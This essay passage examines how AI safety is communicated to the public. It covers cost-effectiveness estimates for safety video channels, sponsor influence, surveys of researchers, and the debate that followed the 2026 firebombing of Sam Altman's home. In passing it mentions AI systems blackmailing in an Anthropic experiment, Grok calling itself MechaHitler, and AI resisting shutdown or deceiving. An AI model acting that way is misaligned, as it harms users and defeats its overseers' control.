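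That judgement came largely from the 50 or so people who all named Miles first when Abramovitch asked them about AI safety video creators. He had messaged four of them, acquaintances who worked in the field, and met the rest at a San Francisco workspace called Mox and at a weekly social event. Their answers are evidence that people in AI circles know Miles, but not that his viewers are likely to enter the field. Even if all 1,100 or so people working in AI safety had watched him, they would be about 0.1% of an audience of a million. Abramovitch also considered using income as a guide, which would have given the average American a weight of 7. He rejected it partly because he would rather reach a poor computer science student than a moderately successful property developer.

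### How the scores moved

Miles disputed the estimate in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the version of the article posted on a forum for effective altruists. His own records showed 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for the many videos he had appeared in on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. A search with an AI tool suggested that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the years when Miles had worked without pay. The table shows how these choices change the score if the audience weight stays at 12.

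| Viewing time | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million minutes (first estimate) | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| 46.4 million (Miles's records) | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The last row overstates Miles's cost-effectiveness, because it counts all the time people spent watching the Computerphile videos as his but leaves out his unpaid work and whatever Computerphile spent. The first row understates it. The two rows differ by a factor of 15, so a donor deciding between two channels would need to know which row in the table is closest to the truth.

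Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, objected to his account's score of 18. He said the evaluators had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 in costs, although he had done only four weeks of work under his grant, at $2,000 a week. With both corrections, he calculated a score of 389. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing time but not to lower the cost, because Trazzi had been posting for thirteen weeks, mostly unpaid. Counting all thirteen weeks at $2,000 each put the cost at $26,000, and Trazzi's 4.15 million minutes of viewing time came to 160 minutes per dollar.

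The two men disagreed about quality as much as they did about data. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall weight of 0.1, while Trazzi thought they deserved about 1, having halved his first estimate of their fidelity after a reader objected. At 160 minutes per dollar, the clips score 16 with Abramovitch's weight and about 160 with Trazzi's. Abramovitch's weight was no less subjective than Trazzi's, although Trazzi obviously wanted a better score, and Abramovitch had encouraged readers to substitute their own.

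Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that the hundredth minute somebody watches matters much less than the first, so he ranked the ten channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and Miles had 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes using their geometric mean, Trazzi fell to fifth. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, was in the top two in all three of Dickens's rankings, and the debate programme Doom Debates was always last. Its host replied that a first-year score undervalues a channel that may grow.

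AI in Context owed its high rank to a single film, which shows the danger of predicting from past success. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on the film of *AI 2027* and $174,000 on the same team's next one, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. By that December, the first had brought about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second about 145. The second had been out for three months less, but views of both had tailed off. Even the second film brought far more viewing per dollar than advertising would have.

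The evaluators had an interest in the result as well. Chen disclosed at the start of the article that Manifund funded such videos and might run a fellowship for creators. Mox then advertised one by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos produced about 120 minutes of viewing, and Chen later co-founded Frame. Acting on one's own research is not improper, but the average for ten surviving channels is a poor guide to how a group of newcomers will do, because it leaves out everyone who tried and gave up.

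### Watching, learning and acting

A more basic objection is that nobody wants viewer-minutes for their own sake. One commenter compared counting them to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agrees that he ultimately cares about things like career changes, protests and letters to governments, but defends minutes as a rough measure of engagement. He argues that people rarely act because of a one-minute clip, and more often act because of a long podcast or a book.

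Ranking videos by minutes watched could easily put them in the opposite order from ranking them by the emails they prompt. The best example is a video by the YouTube creator Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. By Trazzi's account, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or 2.5 for every hundred views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, reached many more people but produced fewer emails. Trazzi attributes this to Siliconversations talking about little besides sending emails, whereas the larger channel explained the risk and put a link underneath. Emails are also only a step towards the final aim, though ControlAI says that thousands of messages from the public helped win the support of more than 100 British lawmakers.

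80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its films is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and are probably paying less attention. The *AI 2027* film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, which is equivalent to between 33 cents and $33 per hour of reading. The organisation would accept even the higher price, but says it has no good data on who is watching or whether they behave differently afterwards.

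The Existential Risk Observatory has tried to estimate how many people its media work persuaded. Its founder reports that an average of 22 per cent of survey participants came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching something, and kept that view. The Observatory multiplied this rate by the circulation of the articles it had helped to place and got 1.8 million people. The founder concedes that the readership estimates may be too high. The result is also doubtful because the survey participants were paid to read the article, while subscribers to the same newspaper may have skipped it.

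A sponsor could get much better evidence by withholding a video from some people. ControlAI might choose 40 similar cities, promote a video in a random half of them, and compare the number of emails to representatives and applications to introductory courses from each half. A month later, it could ask a sample of residents what the video had argued and whether they were worried about AI. If a $160,000 campaign were followed by 100 course applications in the cities where the video was promoted and 60 in the others, it would have brought in about 40 applicants at $4,000 each. Without the comparison, it would seem to have brought in 100 at $1,600 each.

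Creators could help by sharing which views they bought and how many came from subscribers, which YouTube shows them. Subscribers may have heard the argument many times. Trazzi says that some podcasts on the list pay for promotion, and that a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has far fewer likes than is normal for that many viewers. When a video's views are bought, the score mainly measures the price of advertising.

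### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz says his video about an Anthropic experiment reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder". His success shows that measuring videos by viewing time rewards more alarming titles.

If a new title takes a video from 100,000 views to 10 million and people watch the same share of it, the score rises a hundredfold. An evaluator who thought the title misleading would have to cut the fidelity weight to a hundredth of its old value to cancel the gain. The extra views also bring in advertising revenue. Spartz says his videos earn $4 to $7 per thousand views, so 10 million views would earn $40,000 to $70,000. Because Abramovitch subtracts revenue from cost, a successful title lowers the score's denominator as well as raising its numerator. If a channel's revenue equaled its costs, the denominator would be zero. Abramovitch admits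 that one profitable podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

The formula also ignores people who see a title and scroll past. If people click one time in twenty, a video with 10 million views had its title shown 200 million times. In the other 190 million cases, someone saw only the title and didn't hear that Anthropic had staged the whole situation.

Like Spartz, 80,000 Hours experiments with titles, and it calls repeated testing of titles and cover images "crucial" to its first film's success. This testing favors the title that more people click on, whether or not it is the more accurate one. Sponsors who care about accuracy could ask a researcher who disagrees with them to approve the title along with the script.

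### Who pays, and who tells the audience

The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The rule is sensible, but it lets creators decide how prominent the disclosure is. Viewers are more likely to notice a spoken acknowledgement at the start of a video than a line in the description under a TikTok clip.

Disclosure also tells viewers that a video was sponsored, but not how the sponsor affected its content. Since September 2026 the institute has given priority to videos about the companies' race to replace people, harmful incidents, and how people might lose control of AI. A creator can be completely honest in making such videos, and may already have held the same views. But a creator whose research led them to conclude that the danger was exaggerated would have a hard time getting a second grant.

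Hank Green's AI videos show how hard it is to judge a sponsor's influence from outside. A critic writing at fromjason.xyz accuses Green of repeating the arguments of advocacy groups and AI companies, and lists ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic among the videos' sources. Green told the Inquirer that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. He pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, and said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly". This suggests that ControlAI's sponsorship did not buy his agreement, but it did buy his audience's attention, which may have been all the group wanted.

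The Berkeley camp tried not to influence its fellows at all. Ronny Fernandez, one of its organisers, said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to make a video arguing against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that did this. The organisers had chosen the fellows, who lived in a centre of the rationalist community and had visits from some of the field's best-known figures, so the camp didn't need to script their videos. Another organiser said the camp could call on the creators later if it ever needed them. A rule about labelling sponsored videos would not cover videos made as favours.

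Creators at Frame may also come to depend on a small group of funders. Singh reports that 60 per cent of the first fellows went on to receive money or contracts from organisations including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. He presents this as a success, and it was for people trying to make a living, but it also means that a fellow's next employer was quite likely to be an organisation with a position on AI. Political opponents of the movement have emphasised such connections. They include David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who alleged that there was a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025).

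### Donors and newsrooms

Philanthropists also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists and funds them to work at major newsrooms, and the organisation that runs it also publishes Transformer. Vox's Future Perfect section, which covers causes favoured by effective altruists, began in 2018 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation.

Critics object that a donor can shape the news without speaking to an editor. A newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose between AI, phones and social media, but if a donor pays for a second reporter who covers only AI, readers will see more about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that articles about extinction rarely explain who funds the people they quote. Her complaint would be stronger if a donor who shared those people's concerns also paid the writer. The usual answer is that editors assign and check the work, donors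 have no say in it, and readers are told about the funding.

Vox's Future Perfect section had accepted a grant for a reporting project from Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation. When his cryptocurrency company collapsed in 2022, Vox disclosed the grant in its coverage and put the project on hold. That was the right response, but disclosure could not undo the decision to take money from somebody the section might need to investigate.

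Transformer's article about the Berkeley camp is a fairer test of independence, because the reporter was writing about people close to her publisher's own field. She mentioned that Transformer's publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship. She also described a party where guests volunteered for waterboarding, an obscene question on the application form, and one mentor's view that the organisers could not bear to lose control of the story. A publicist would have left all of this out. But Transformer also dismisses the charge that donors are manufacturing a popular movement as a red herring, and its philanthropic backing gives it some interest in that conclusion. A larger test could compare funded reporters with colleagues on the same newspapers, and count how often each group quotes sceptics and explains who pays the people it quotes.

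Some members of Frame's second cohort have moved from journalism to work outside newsrooms. The Frame Fellowship announced that a former CNBC correspondent would make a series with Andon Labs about its AI experiments, and that an investigative journalist who had worked for The New York Times would produce videos with The Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account. Both know how to check a story, but at a newspaper an editor with no stake in the campaign could have refused to run their work.

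## What publicity did to the field's standing

Machine-learning researchers build the systems that AI safety is about, and reporters and politicians ask them whether the warnings are credible. Their opinion therefore affects the field's standing more than almost any other group's.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Three quarters had heard of AI safety, though a few may have been thinking of topics such as self-driving cars. Only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the field's central problem (a later count gave 41 per cent).

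Gates put two arguments to them: that a highly intelligent system will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that it will have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The interviewees were divided on both. Sceptics replied that engineers would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would choose a goal with such consequences, or that researchers would solve the problem as part of their normal work. These are engineering objections, which a person can hold without confusing Bostrom's argument with *The Terminator*. Other interviewees had apparently given the subject little thought. Thirty said at some point that general AI would never arrive, but nine of those thirty also gave an estimate of when it would arrive in the same conversation.

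About half a year later, 51 per cent said the interview had lastingly affected their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for one conversation, but they are self-reported, and a lasting effect could include becoming more sceptical.

In a follow-up study, about 28 conference authors each read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and generally liked technical pieces by people in their own field. They rated an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest, though both were favourites among effective altruists. Readers complained of philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted more evidence. But the two lowest-rated pieces were also among the most direct about extinction, so some readers may have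 disliked the conclusion as well as the style. Nobody measured whether any of the eight pieces changed readers' minds.

### Respect without agreement

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to do so. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

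| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
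| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Advocates like to quote the first figure, given as 78 per cent in Field's abstract, which shows that most respondents considered catastrophic risk a proper concern for their profession. Many of the same people thought that others exaggerated the risk. Academics and engineers in industry leaned towards calling the risks overstated, and they differed from the safety researchers more on this statement than on any other. The next widest gap was over whether people could simply turn off a bad system.

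Few respondents knew about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that very different goals, such as curing a disease and winning at chess, would each give a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, another 16 per cent or so knew a little, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.

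Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Knowing the idea barely correlated (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and worried about the risks, could have produced much of the pattern by themselves. The pattern could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

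Field also asked each participant to read one of four texts, including an excerpt from Bill Joy's Wired essay of 2000 and one by Stuart Russell. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, the texts should have had some effect. But only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

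### Did science fiction delay acceptance?

Some researchers associated AI safety with fiction or with Kurzweil. When Field asked for the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described conscious machines that try to eliminate people "like many movies". Another, asked what was wrong with the text they had read, compared its extrapolations to those in Kurzweil's books. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger have drowned out the technical literature, but did not test this.

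Nearly all of the rise in researchers' support for prioritising safety research came before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. In January 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts released a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, about 70 per cent of whom wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had. The figure had been 49 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in the summer of 2022. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile of the survey's leader, wrongly says that the researchers surveyed all agreed on the need to prioritise safety research. Support rose even though the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly stayed at 5 per cent over the same years.

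Newspapers were still illustrating the subject with metal skeletons during those years, so the association with films did not prevent acceptance. It may have delayed it, but a lack of evidence explains the delay at least as well. Before about 2020, researchers had no general-purpose systems on which to test claims about deception or resistance to shutdown. Once language models could hold a conversation and write programs, researchers could run the experiments they had been asking for. The profession was also gaining new members, and in the 2022 survey those with five years' experience or less were more worried than their seniors. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings probably made the subject more respectable, but they came after most of the change.

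### The field's own list of mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 people who work on AI safety what their community had got wrong. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the answers as *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Nine people criticised the community's reliance on long theoretical arguments, eight its insularity and six its messaging. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped to create OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

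The interviewees meant several things by insularity. Some regretted that the community had dismissed researchers who study bias and discrimination, although both groups want independent audits and tests before a system's release. Others complained that safety researchers published on their own forums, where their work got less criticism than it would have in an academic journal, or that they ignored what social scientists know about human values. Two objected to jargon, including "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the initials of Yudkowsky's Potter novel. The novel had recruited people who enjoyed it, but newcomers who had not read it could feel they had walked in on a cult. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate because some rationalists did not want too many less clever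 people to join.

The interviewees disagreed about publicity. Four thought some public voices were too extreme or too strange, and several named Yudkowsky or PauseAI. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought instead that people in the field were too afraid of plain statements such as "AI might take over", which attract attention and express the worry clearly. Ben Cottier, another interviewee, thought the community should have prepared better explanations and replies for when the subject became mainstream.

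Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but McLean could not get an interview with anyone from it. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic then and still does, defended MIRI's theoretical work by saying that there had been no capable models to experiment on. Transformer uses the interviews to argue that the field needs ordinary people, but they only partly support that case. Most of the complaints about insularity concerned academics, other disciplines and language, and only three of the 17 interviewees said that the community had undervalued public support and government policy.

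### Why the field avoided the public

AI safety organisations also avoided the public for reasons besides the fear of starting a race to build superintelligence. Many thought the problem was technical, so a few dozen good researchers would matter more than a million sympathisers. According to Jamie Bernardi, one of McLean's interviewees, rationalists also distrusted governments and doubted that countries could coordinate. Those who cared about policy could often speak directly to officials and company executives, and saw little point in explaining themselves to the public. Elmore said people had also persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they most enjoyed.

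MIRI ran the Singularity Summits for years and Yudkowsky wrote a novel that anyone could read, so Transformer oversimplifies when it says MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades. But the summits and the novel were ways of finding talented people and donors, and MIRI and Yudkowsky didn't use them to ask the public to demand anything of a government.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, explaining that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders had also seen the public and politicians take the warnings of 2023 more seriously than expected. Publicity had thus changed the strategy of the organisation that had been warning longest. There was also much less reason to fear that speaking out would start a race, since one was already under way. The new approach led to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Soares's speech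 at the San Francisco protest in March 2026.

### Experts or a movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. According to Transformer, he thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints about AI will eventually stop campaigning on extinction risk. Campaigners can draw a crowd by opposing a data centre, but stopping one data centre does nothing to make superintelligence controllable. Leicht admits that doing without a movement has a drawback, because a small circle of people who think they understand the problem has drifted far from everyone else. He told Transformer that he had no solution.

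Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not the experts approve, and that organised groups will shape the result. In his view, the industry will always have more money and influence than a group of experts with a good argument, so the field needs allies who can deliver votes. McCoy thinks job losses, surveillance and data centres are all results of a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power. John Sherman, the video producer turned campaigner, also wants campaigners to approach parents and people who live near data centres. He still worries most about extinction, but thinks it takes "side roads" to bring people to that concern.

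Sherman's career illustrates Leicht's fear. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. The Center could hardly keep a spokesman who had said this, because its one-sentence statement had gained its force from distinguished signatories.

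Later events gave each side some support. Politicians did little about the AI employees' letter of July 2026 but responded quickly once Jacob Coxon's resignation caught the public's attention. This favours McCoy, because the letter had far more expertise behind it. But in November voters passed dozens of local restrictions on data centres, while the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence stayed in committee. That is close to what Leicht predicted, though a few months is too short to judge either strategy.

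Transformer cites climate change as an encouraging precedent because it grew from a concern of scientists into a worldwide cause without a matching rise in danger to oil executives. But in the United States it also became one of the most partisan subjects in politics, and Cottier had warned McLean that polarisation leads to less action. Since 2023, concern about AI in daily life has risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, so the field could end up with a large movement that only one party listens to.

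### "Doomers", super PACs and unlikely allies

As the field became better known, it gained well-funded opponents. One was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by investors and AI executives. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving expected to commit far more than that to AI safety and related work in 2026, but mostly for research and training, and American charities may not support candidates.

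The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. The PACs also allege that the regulation these people want would favour Anthropic. Some of the field's largest donors did invest early in the company, but that does not show that the warnings are insincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the AI labs, but he does think many are "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

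"Doomer" is useful to opponents because it describes a temperament, so a politician who uses it doesn't have to explain why an argument is wrong. It also puts people who want safety tests in the same group as people who want to ban superintelligence. But the field had a reputation problem before the word caught on. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley regarded effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington regarded them as "the devil".

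The field also had some surprising allies. The Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, endorsed a declaration on AI policy along with the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed too. The declaration's headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and accountability for AI companies, which people can support without expecting extinction. As with the open letters of 2023, attracting such a broad range of signatories depended on not emphasising the most disputed claim.

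Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, thinks this fight has hurt people outside both camps. She says money has polarised the debate, so officials now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, and civil rights get less attention than they need. Her complaint differs from the distraction hypothesis because she blames the quarrel over extinction, including the industry's side of it, more than the idea itself.

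### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he had threatened to burn down the building. He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges.

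Officials say he was carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and executives of other AI companies. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reproduces a passage they quoted, in which the writer says that someone who urges others to kill must lead by example. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. The defence disputes that account. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026) reports that a public defender called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's illness, an accusation the district attorney denied. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

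Both sides accept that the accused man feared AI, but they disagree about whether that fear explains what prosecutors say he did. His lawyer described him as someone who had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger. Fear of AI and psychosis could both be part of the explanation, because a person in a psychotic state may fear what he has been reading about. Transformer nevertheless wrote within weeks as if the motive were settled. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him, though that request is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

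Some of the reporting made the political motive look more certain than it was. Newsmax, printing an Associated Press story, quoted the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian as promising to treat the attack "as an act of domestic terrorism". Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026) quoted the whole sentence, in which Missakian promised this if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An editor had cut that condition, as writers used to cut the condition from Good's sentence about the last invention.

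Advocacy groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI said the suspect had never had a role in the group but had joined its public chat forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Some people on Reddit and Instagram celebrated the attack. Transformer attributes this to outsiders angry at powerful executives and compares it to the admiration for the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Joking comments are a poor measure of public opinion, but they suggest that people can be hostile to an AI company for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

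Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those in the industry who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Altman's response was more mixed. In a blog post quoted in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and mentioned an incendiary article, probably a critical New Yorker piece about him rather than a warning about superintelligence. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to tone down their language.

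One case cannot show that warnings cause violence or that they are harmless. It is too little even to estimate how often such attacks happen. If attacks occur independently at some average rate, seeing exactly one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Researchers would have to count threats against AI executives before and after bursts of warnings, and compare them with threats against executives in industries not accused of endangering humanity. They would also have to allow for anger over jobs and data centres. Counting both the firebombing and a shooting at Altman's house as results of the warnings would be a guess. Police arrested two people over the shooting within 48 hours of the firebombing, but the two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police later released them while they investigated.

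A harder objection is that the argument itself seems to permit violence. Transformer suggests that someone who believes AI will kill everyone might see arson as the lesser evil, like diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of many. But in the trolley problem the lever is certain to work. Burning one executive's house would not stop his company, and if it did, several rivals would carry on. It would also hinder the international agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares think is needed, since governments would have to trust the people proposing it. The belief that AI could cause extinction therefore gives no good reason for such an attack. A person in distress may not reason this far, however, so campaigners still have cause to avoid phrases such as Sherman's, which someone in the audience may take literally.
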